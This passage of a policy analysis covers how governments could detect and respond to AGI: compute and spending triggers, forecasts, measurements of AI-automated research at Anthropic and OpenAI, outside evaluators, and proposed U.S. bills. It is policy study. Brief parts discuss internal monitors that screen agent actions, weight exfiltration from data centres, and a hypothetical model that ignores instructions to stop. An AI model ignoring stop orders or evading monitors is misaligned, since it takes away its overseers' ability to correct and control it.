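A law can avoid part of this problem by basing coverage on who is training a model instead of how large the model is. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to regulate large AI developers as companies, using a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research and development. A company that spends $10 billion a year on research would stay covered even if its next model needed a tenth of the usual compute. Research spending would also include the experiments that the EU's count leaves out.

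California and New York place their heaviest duties on developers that pass both the 10^26 compute test and the $500 million revenue test. California's bill originally set the revenue figure at $100 million. New York's original act used a threshold of $100 million in total spending on training compute per developer, but the amendment replaced this with California's test.

Revenue is easy to verify, but a company can do advanced research without selling products. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell. If such a company trained a model above 10^26 operations, it would have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. This exemption is a problem for early warning of AGI,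 because outsiders never see the models of a company that sells nothing.

The law covers only companies that meet both the compute test and the revenue test, so a rich company could fall outside it if better algorithms let it train only models below 10^26 operations. Covering any company that met *either* a compute test or a research-spending test would be more robust, though it might include a carmaker or a bank with a large AI budget and no frontier model.

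A company-based trigger gives officials a list of companies to question, but they still need some idea of when the answers will matter, because a company does not become more likely to build AGI in the month it crosses the spending line.

### Whether trends give a date

METR's time horizons are the obvious trend to extend, because they measure what models do instead of what developers put into them. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic are close to four months, in the middle of that range.

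Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, when METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. It would have to double 3.4 times to reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) and 7 times to reach a year (about 2,000 hours).

| Doubling time | Horizon of one working month | Horizon of one working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 131 days | Mid-2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | Late 2029 |

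These dates are less exact than they look. The 16-hour horizon is a lower bound, and METR's confidence interval for it spans 2.7 doublings, or almost a year of growth at the middle rate. METR's March correction, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%, moves the dates by only one to two months.

A bigger difficulty is deciding which column is relevant to AGI, since METR's tasks are mainly software work. Someone who thinks AGI requires year-long projects will forecast it one to two years later than someone who thinks month-long projects are enough, even with the same data. The trend could also slow if chips or money ran short, or speed up if AI systems did more of the research.

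Forecasters try to account for all this, and they disagree by decades. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures group published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. The group's April 2026 update, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimated that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, faster than the seven months METR had reported a year earlier. By itself, this faster growth would make the group's forecast dates earlier. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's median forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a stronger version.

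The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, got much later dates from its panel of experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions.

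The experts' 2050 figure is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Combining the medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so the even-odds date would be later. The definition is also demanding, because AGI has to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That probably explains some of the gap with Metaculus, but not all. Sarma and colleagues point out that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they agree on the definition.

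### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of AGI have long been known for being too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but he was off by at least four decades.

Recent forecasts about specific achievements have mostly underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3% that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. One surprise can't show that a forecast of 2.3% was unreasonable, but the same forecasters also underestimated progress on several standard benchmarks. In 2026 the institute said recent results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating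 progress.

Large surveys have moved in the same direction. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to outperform people at every task 13 years earlier than those surveyed in 2022 did, and their forecast for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. A forecast that shifts by 13 or 48 years after one year of news can't have been based on strong evidence. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

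Surveys, prediction sites and models based on compute have all moved their forecasts for AGI earlier. This is reasonable evidence that AGI will arrive sooner than forecasters used to expect, but it is weaker than it seems, because the forecasters read the same benchmark results and each other's forecasts. Some forecasts have also moved later. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures group's new model put fully automated coding several years later than its earlier model had.

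No one has a track record of forecasting AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has hardly any resolved forecasts to help judge whose predictions to trust. Someone who accurately forecast AI results in mathematics competitions may have no special insight into when a machine could run a hospital department.

### What a regulator could do with the range

A forecast range from 2027 to after 2050 is too wide for a law that takes effect "two years before AGI", but it can still help officials decide what to prepare and how often to check for signs of AGI. Sarma and colleagues compare this with military planning, in which officials prepare for a plausible and serious attack without first agreeing on its probability. They also want forecasts that show how the odds would change under different policies. A 20% chance of AGI by 2030 is of little use to a minister who cannot tell whether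 a proposed rule would change it.

The frequency of reports is a good place to start, because it depends on how fast models change and not on when AGI arrives. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between yearly reports but only about 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. A regulator that allowed for even a modest chance of AGI before 2030 would probably want quarterly reports. If AGI were decades away, the extra reports would mean some wasted paperwork, and the regulator could require them less often later. A ban or a cap on compute would do much more harm if forecasts of early AGI were wrong, so it needs better evidence than a forecast.

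The EU could also ask every developer that notifies it of a large training run to forecast the model's results on a few named tests. It now requests such forecasts only from developers contesting their status. After training, the developer would report the actual scores. Five companies training three large models a year each would produce 15 comparisons annually. Within a couple of years, that would be enough to show whether developers can predict their own models' scores and whether their forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

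A company might lower its predictions to avoid attention. A regulator could discourage this by having an outside evaluator run the same tests after training and by asking for an explanation whenever a model did far better than predicted. If such surprises became more frequent, officials would have reason to rely less on any forecast made before training, including forecasts that AGI was far away.

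## Can outsiders tell how far AI research has been automated?

Forecasts that extend past trends usually rely on AI research continuing at a familiar pace. If AI systems take over more of the research, the pace could change inside a company before anyone outside noticed. If a developer that releases a model every six months speeds up its research tenfold, its next release will contain five years of progress at the old rate. The company could build AGI and start using it between two releases, without any public test giving warning.

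In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe this possibility as a "major strategic surprise". They report on a closed workshop that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They write that automation could make AI more dangerous by leaving researchers with less understanding of their own companies' work and everybody with less time to notice and respond to new abilities. Participants disagreed widely about the likelihood of an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and that governments should prepare for it now.

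### Work, tasks and progress

Companies' figures on automation may measure the share of research work that AI does, how much faster AI makes a particular task, or how much faster AI as a whole is improving. Only faster overall progress brings AGI closer, but people often treat the three measures as the same thing.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Staff spend 50 days writing code, 30 waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips, and 20 deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI then writes the code ten times as fast, the project takes 55 days. AI now does half of the original work, but the project goes only 1.8 times as fast. If half of all AI progress comes from such research and the other half from buying more chips, overall progress is only about 1.4 times as fast.

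Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up could not exceed 1/(1 − p). That limit is 2 when AI does half the work, 10 when it does 90%, and 100 when it does 99%.

Most of the acceleration could therefore come very late. Small errors in measuring AI's share also matter more as the share grows, because the maximum speedup is 20-fold at 95% and 50-fold at 98%. An official who saw the share rise steadily from 50% to 90% over two years might expect a few more years of gradual change, and could be badly wrong.

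By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Human review of that code then became the slowest step, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported. The 80% figure was accurate as far as anyone knows, but it did not mean that Anthropic's research was going five times as fast.

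### Why experts read the same data differently

Workshop participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to extremely capable systems or slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important tasks. Toner and colleagues found that the two groups often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how research works.

People who expect an explosion think AI's help compounds: a model that makes researchers 20% more productive helps them build one that makes them ten times as productive, and the faster research soon overcomes any bottlenecks. Progress could instead stall if AI automates more and more research but the discoveries are too small to keep the process going. Others apply Amdahl's law and expect AI to take over coding and experiments while people still devise research programmes and run data centres, which would limit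 the overall pace. On the "expanding pie" view, automation keeps creating a need for new kinds of work that only people can do.

All four views could fit the same figures for years. If AI's share of research tasks rose from 30% to 60%, someone who expects an explosion would see this as halfway to one. Someone who expects a plateau could reply that AI was doing the tasks easiest to describe and check, so the rapid rise only meant it would reach the hard ones sooner. Evidence of weakness is just as ambiguous. In 2025 models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, which one participant might take as a sign of limited intelligence and another as a software problem that somebody would soon fix.

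Toner and colleagues think it may be hard to detect an extreme scenario in advance or to rule one out. They arrange research tasks on a ladder, starting with engineering, then running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting the direction of research. AI would have to master the top of the ladder before it could automate everything, but there may be little evidence of progress there until shortly before full automation. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for generating ideas or for strategy. They suggest measuring how quickly AI climbs from one step to the next. This would help if the steps were about equally hard, but nobody knows whether they are.

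Some evidence about the upper steps has since appeared. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. The models had to propose and test hypotheses, and they improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. The difference is large, but the experiment covered only one problem and two people, and the result comes from the company that makes the models.

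Even full automation of AI research would not necessarily produce AGI immediately. Some participants thought that a system able to do AI research would obviously be good at most other things. Others thought it would need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error in the real world, before it could run a factory or develop a drug. If the second group is right, governments could still act during the delay between automated research and AGI. Toner and colleagues suggest checking whether models are learning new tasks from fewer examples, which would make a long delay less likely.

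Despite these doubts, participants wanted much better data. The report rates some indicators as especially valuable, some as especially feasible to collect now, and a few as both.

| Indicator | Rating | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can complete | Valuable and feasible | Does not measure use inside companies |
| Success at messy tasks without a clear pass mark | Valuable | Few good tests exist |
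| Learning new facts and skills while working | Valuable | Few good tests exist |
| Size and difficulty of tasks staff hand to AI | Valuable | Companies may keep it secret |
| Speed at which training methods improve | Valuable and feasible | More chips can also speed up research |
| Researchers' own impressions | Valuable and feasible | People misjudge their productivity |
| Gap between internal and public models | Feasible | Only the company knows it |

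How fast training methods improve comes closest to measuring overall progress. A company can track how much compute it needs to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If its researchers used to halve that amount every eight months and now halve it every four, this part of their research is going twice as fast. The company would still have to work out whether AI caused the speedup, since extra chips also let people run more experiments.

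People who expect a plateau would find it hard to explain a sustained acceleration on this measure. But officials would need several periods of data to tell whether the acceleration was sustained, and they might not have that long in an intelligence explosion.

### What the companies report

In early 2026, Anthropic itself had little evidence about whether its models could automate research. It argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of doing so because the model could not easily replace an entry-level researcher. The model had mastered most of the company's tests for this, so the judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research before it could replace anyone.

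Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, was much more detailed. The company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where no person is involved. "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Anthropic found no area that had reached AL5.

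The rise over six months is too large to dismiss, but Anthropic's 26% figure is uncertain. It depends on how the company divides work into tasks and how much weight it gives each one. A hundred small software fixes could count for more than the decision to change how the company trains its next model. AI agents also leave written records of everything they do, while a researcher may record an important idea in a single line. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work.

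Anthropic also published figures on supervision. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reached a person. The monitors may well be good, but the small amount of human review fits the workshop's expectation that people would follow less of the research as AI did more of it.

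OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI mostly measured how much its staff use AI. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, and the median researcher's daily agent use would have cost a customer more than $600.

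An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whatever the agent achieves, so OpenAI had not effectively quadrupled its research staff. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, but researchers also had many more chips. OpenAI says overall progress probably won't keep pace with these numbers.

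After OpenAI restricted work with its Astra models in August, the computation it allotted to them fell by a further 59.2% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of what was freed. This matters to anyone planning a limit on research, because an outsider who saw only the Astra figure would have thought that training had slowed sharply.

Officials cannot compare Anthropic's 26% with OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays because the two figures measure different things. However, OpenAI sorted its agents' work using a list of research activities that also came from Epoch, so a common standard may be close. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same index from their own data, with outside validation.

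### METR's assessment of Anthropic

People outside the companies had been looking for an acceleration in AI progress since the spring. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on Claude Mythos Preview, suggested that the model's jump on a general index of ability might be the start of a faster trend. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examined benchmarks, company revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computation. Todd found some signs of acceleration but thought that AI had probably not yet made researchers productive enough to cause a large one. In August, according to IFP, Epoch's independent benchmarking still showed no recent speed-up.

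Three months later METR reached a different conclusion, using data that none of them had. Between 12 August and 29 October it studied Anthropic's internal records and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, most of which it attributed to AI.

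The estimate included three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that anyone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen steady progress apart from a single jump with Mythos, but that this interpretation doesn't fit the data once the internal models are included. If he is right, the best public data could not reveal a doubling in the pace of research at a leading company while it was happening.

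METR's figure also has limits. METR analysed the scores independently, but Anthropic supplied them from its own version of Epoch's index. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff partly disagreed about the evidence and that the figure concerns "well specified tasks". Progress on such tasks could double while models remained poor at choosing what to research.

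Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold speed-up on about half the work and none on the rest would give an overall speed-up of 1.9, so both figures can be roughly right. But the twelvefold figure is an average from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own speed. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the study's abstract.

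In that trial, a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the programmers thought it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, they would still be 8 times as productive. The trial is therefore a good reason to doubt the exact figure, but a weak reason to think AI doesn't help them, particularly since it tested much older models.

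| Finding | What it measures | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude "leads" 26% of research work | Share of work | Anthropic |
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Amount of AI use | OpenAI |
| About 12 times as productive | Speed of individual work | Anthropic staff, through polls and interviews |
| Models improving 1.9 times as fast | Overall progress, including unreleased models | METR, from Anthropic's data |
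| No recent speed-up by August | Overall progress | Epoch |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material, but it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

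The redactions affect the question that divided the CSET workshop. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. Readers who expect a plateau therefore can't check whether METR looked for the obstacles they have in mind.

### Publishing more figures

The least intrusive way to learn more is to have companies publish figures like these regularly. IFP proposed this in August 2026, in response to the July letter in which AI company employees asked for the ability to pace development. The proposed figures include how models perform on long and messy tasks, how much better internal models are than public ones, how often people intervene in AI's work, and how much computation goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people. IFP also wants companies to disclose how they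 manage the risks of automated research and what goes wrong, and to publish the documents that set out how they want their models to behave.

California and New York require companies to cover internal use in their safety frameworks, but neither state requires any figures on automated research. IFP wants Congress to mandate disclosure about risk management and incidents, but would leave the data on automation to voluntary publication and industry pressure. OpenAI goes further and says that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

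OpenAI seems to have the better argument here. A company whose research suddenly accelerated would have a strong commercial reason to stop publishing, just when the figures mattered most. But a legal duty also has drawbacks. Some workshop participants with government experience told CSET that companies share useful information informally. These participants feared that strict rules would give lawyers more control over what officials hear. A law that named particular measures could also go out of date within a year or two.

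The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June, would avoid some of this by requiring a report when specific events occur. According to IFP, it covers models used only inside companies, including any that has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI research. Officials would get a warning without collecting statistics every quarter. But if "materially" includes a doubling in the pace of research, Anthropic might already have had to report, and if it means something much larger, the report might arrive very late.

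IFP thinks the loss of secrecy is manageable, except for new breakthroughs, because most leading companies in the United States and China probably know the general facts about how AI improves. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, is more worried. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions in METR's report, saying that explaining what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

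McCandlish's objection is reasonable for a description of a new training method but much weaker for a single number such as 1.9, which Anthropic allowed METR to publish. A competitor that sees the number learns that a large acceleration is possible and may try harder to achieve one, but it does not learn how. Regular disclosure of the pace of progress, the gap between internal and public models, and the rate of human intervention would give officials much of the warning they need while revealing fairly little to competitors, though officials would still have to trust the company's calculations.

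### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders who work inside a company can check its figures. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of research that Claude leads. McCandlish said that METR's study was separate from this plan but showed why the plan was a good idea.

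Embedded evaluators with permanent access could see an acceleration as it happened. METR's study took 11 weeks, and two of the three unreleased models apparently finished training during that time. Embedded evaluators could compare each new model with the last within days, ask researchers which tasks they had stopped doing themselves, and notice when a team began to accept AI's decisions without reading them. A company would also find it harder to choose flattering figures if they could see the ones it left out.

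Giving evaluators access creates a moderate security risk. Every additional person with access is another possible target for spies, and evaluators who work with several developers could accidentally carry one company's methods to another. Evaluators who know about an unreleased model also have information that could move a developer's share price, which matters because Anthropic planned to offer shares to the public in November. Companies can manage this with confidentiality agreements and trading bans, as they do for accountants, but confidentiality agreements also make it harder for an evaluator to warn the public.

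Who controls publication therefore matters as much as who gets access. If the company can redact a report, the evaluators should at least be able to give the full version to a government office. A second organisation reading the same evidence separately would also help, because METR and Anthropic researchers were both uncertain how to combine it. METR accepts donations but no payment for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest. However, companies give it access and free use of their models, and a company that disliked its conclusions could stop inviting it.

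IFP wants the government to place staff from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the leading companies and to give the centre at least $84 million a year. If Congress made access compulsory, these officials would not need a company's invitation, as outside groups do. Companies might trust officials less than outside groups with commercial secrets, and IFP itself says that any new system should be hard to misuse.

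### Access to unreleased models

A company could also let outside researchers run the same tests on its newest internal and public models and measure the gap themselves. If the internal model could complete tasks four times as long as the public model could, and earlier models had taken eight months to improve that much, the researchers would know that the public model was about eight months behind at the earlier rate of progress.

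Tests by outside researchers would be better evidence of a model's abilities than a company's own scores, since the researchers could choose tasks the developer had never seen. They would reveal much less about automation, because a model's abilities do not show how many copies the company runs, what it lets them decide, or whether staff check their work. A developer could have an excellent research model and hardly use it, or get a lot of research done with a mediocre one by running it on thousands of chips.

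The weights could stay on the company's servers, so giving outside researchers access would make theft only slightly easier. Misuse is a larger concern, because internal models may lack the safeguards of a public release. Rivals who obtained enough of the model's answers could also train their own models on them. A company could reduce both risks by admitting only a few researchers and limiting how much they use the model. These limits would weaken the tests, since a group with a few hundred queries would probably underestimate what the developer's own staff can do with the model.

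### Transparent data centres

The AI 2040 plan includes the most open arrangement. The United States and China would agree to limit AI development, and all frontier research would take place in data centres that both governments monitor. Customers would use finished models in separate centres. In the research centres, a sealed database that no person could view directly would hold the model weights and some of the training data. Nearly everything else, including code, experiments and the AI systems' written reasoning, would be open to inspection. Members of the public could buy computing time there, test half-trained models and study how the research was going.

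Outsiders could then measure all three quantities themselves by counting the tasks that AI completed, timing them, and checking whether training methods were improving faster. At least the centres covered by the agreement would no longer have secret internal models.

To protect the weights, the centres would send out only about one megabyte per second in total, and a public record would show everything that left. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a million megabytes, so copying it out would take about 11.6 days even if the transfer used the whole connection. The limit would slow a thief but not stop one. The public record would protect the weights better, because somebody would probably notice a transfer that large unless the thief disguised it as ordinary research data.

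Research methods are much harder to protect, and under this arrangement nobody would try very hard. The plan estimates, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects. The figure falls to 47% if researchers work inside a guarded site and only redacted reports come out, and to 14% if nobody can leave or communicate with the outside. By the plan's own account, these estimates don't come from security experts. If they are close, redacting reports would keep surprisingly little secret, because researchers can remember good ideas and take them home.

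Companies would lose most of their advantage over competitors under such openness, which is partly the aim. A developer has less reason to rush towards a risky method if everyone can copy it the same day. Openness might also discourage some safety research, since a company could not hide an experiment that made its model look bad. The largest developers and much of the American government would probably oppose the idea.

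The effect of opening research centres to outsiders also depends heavily on the limits that accompany it. An agreement that slowed the search for better methods would leave fewer new ones to leak. If the United States opened its research centres without such an agreement, outsiders could see clearly how close American companies were to AGI, but so could any secret project trying to build it first.

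## What happens after a test finds a dangerous model?

Suppose evaluators inside a company find that its newest model can carry out serious cyberattacks without help and sometimes ignores instructions to stop. For that finding to lead to a halt, somebody has to report it, and the report has to reach a person with authority over the model. There also has to be a rule for what that person should do, and somebody has to be able to enforce the decision. If any of these steps is missing, the company decides what happens next.

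California's S.B. 53 mostly covers reporting, and it doesn't empower any official to stop a training run or withdraw a model. It does give some legal force to a company's own promises, because the Attorney General can seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its published framework. If a developer commits in its framework to stop training at a certain threshold, it has to stop. But it can remove that commitment as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

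Executive Order 14409 sets up what Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* calls a "voluntary vetting regime". Federal agencies could learn through it that a model was dangerous, but the order gives them no power to act on the result. The government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Congress wrote those controls to keep technology out of foreign hands, so they are an odd basis for deciding whether a model is safe.

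| | Who learns of the danger | What can follow | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, S.B. 53 | The public at release, the state after an incident | A fine for breaking the law or the company's own framework | No power to halt |
| Illinois, S.B. 315 | The same, plus a yearly auditor from 2028 | A fine | No power to halt |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office | An order to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Power over models kept inside a company is in dispute |
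| Frontier Act (proposed) | The Commerce Department | An order suspending development, internal use or release | Needs an imminent catastrophic risk, and is not law |

### What a fine is worth

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of yearly revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion. Illinois can fine a company up to $3 million for repeat violations, or 0.015% of the same revenue. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, which would be $600 million for that company.

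A company would weigh these fines against the revenue it loses by delaying a release. If a new model would raise the company's revenue by 10%, each month of delay costs it about $167 million. A company that cared only about money would therefore pay the Californian fine and release the model on time. The European fine would exceed the revenue lost in a delay of up to three and a half months. Companies also worry about lawsuits and their reputation, and a prosecutor might count several violations, but a $1 million fine is mainly useful for enforcing paperwork requirements.

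Even a $600 million fine might not deter a company that believed it was close to AGI. If its directors thought that continuing gave them a 1% chance of an extra $100 billion in profit, the expected gain would be $1 billion, more than the fine. Preventing AGI would probably require an order to stop, with penalties that grew for as long as the company disobeyed.

The European Commission has had similar powers since 2 August 2026 under Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act. It can evaluate a model itself and require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses faces the 3% fine. These powers cover all four steps for a model on sale in Europe. No American regulator has a comparable general power.

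The power to restrict or recall a model applies to the European market, so an American company could stop selling a model there and keep using it in California to build the next one. The Commission might still demand safeguards in that case, if it won the argument over whether the Act covers internal use. By early December, the Commission's inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic had not led to any public fine or forced withdrawal.

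American states have gone no further. California's November lawsuit asks a court to order changes at OpenAI. Those changes could in principle restrict what the company does with its models, but the case is undecided.

### The Frontier Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would allow the U.S. Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July.

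The Secretary would learn of such risks in two main ways. Every frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt, unlike in California. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would examine internal use as well as releases and report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk that the company was not controlling adequately, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

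Suppose an auditor reached that conclusion on 1 March. The Secretary would know by 4 March and could issue a provisional order the same day, before anyone had prepared a full technical assessment. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The company could then request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse by 18 April. A final order could replace it for another 90 days, until 17 July, and the Secretary could renew that order only with a new finding.

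A company could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order would normally stay in force during the challenge. Courts could not review a provisional order by itself, except on constitutional grounds. Defying either kind of order could cost $10 million a day, which after 60 days would match the European fine on our $20 billion company. Anyone who wilfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years.

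This two-stage procedure suits unreliable tests. In the invented example of 1,000 models used earlier, a test flagged 160 models, of which only 70 were dangerous. If every flagged model faced a long halt, officials would stop 90 harmless models. If officials instead imposed a short halt and ran a second, independent test of the same quality, 49 dangerous models and 9 harmless ones would fail both tests. But officials would then release 21 dangerous models that the first test had caught. They would also need an independent test that they could finish within 45 days, which nobody has for many abilities.

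The bill would do less about AGI itself. It defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons, certain crimes committed without human oversight, or a model evading control. If a test showed that a model matched people at most office work, the Secretary would have no grounds for an order. An official who thought AGI was dangerous in itself would have to show how the model could soon cause such harm.

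The auditor's standard is even looser, because the bill accepts a company's safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor who expected a model to cure several diseases might tolerate a risk that would alarm others, and would not have to refer it, though the Secretary could still act on the risk alone.

The auditors would also start late. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have up to a year after it licensed the first suitable auditor to hire one. If everyone used the full time, companies would not have auditors until at least a year and a half after the bill became law. The emergency power has no such delay, so at first the Secretary would rely mostly on what companies reported.

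The bill would not require the Secretary to act on a finding, however alarming. The Secretary serves the president, and President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A Secretary who shared that view could decline to act on an auditor's referral.

The bill partly addresses the fear that officials would abuse this power for political ends. The Secretary would have to give reasons in writing, tell Congress within three days and publish final orders. These orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the government could not have used export controls against Anthropic's models on that ground, though it might have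 given another reason.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote a second bill from 23 July, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would make companies keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and a company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day.

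That bill might well not apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which came just before it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

Senators from both parties discussed a third approach in September. Under it, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The government could also block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. This would reverse the present position on releases, but it would not cover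 a model that the company kept for itself.

None of this was law at the start of December. Obernolte had hoped that the Frontier Act would get a November hearing and that Congress could vote in December on a package that included it, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Instead, Rep. Lori Trahan began to rewrite the bill. The original would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind it targeted. Her revision of 19 November would let stronger state laws survive, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

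The revision would also let officials order a company to correct inadequate safeguards, as Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports. This could matter more than the emergency power, because an official could demand better monitoring months before anybody could call the danger imminent. Trahan also wants companies to disclose their use of AI to build better AI and to have that use audited. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

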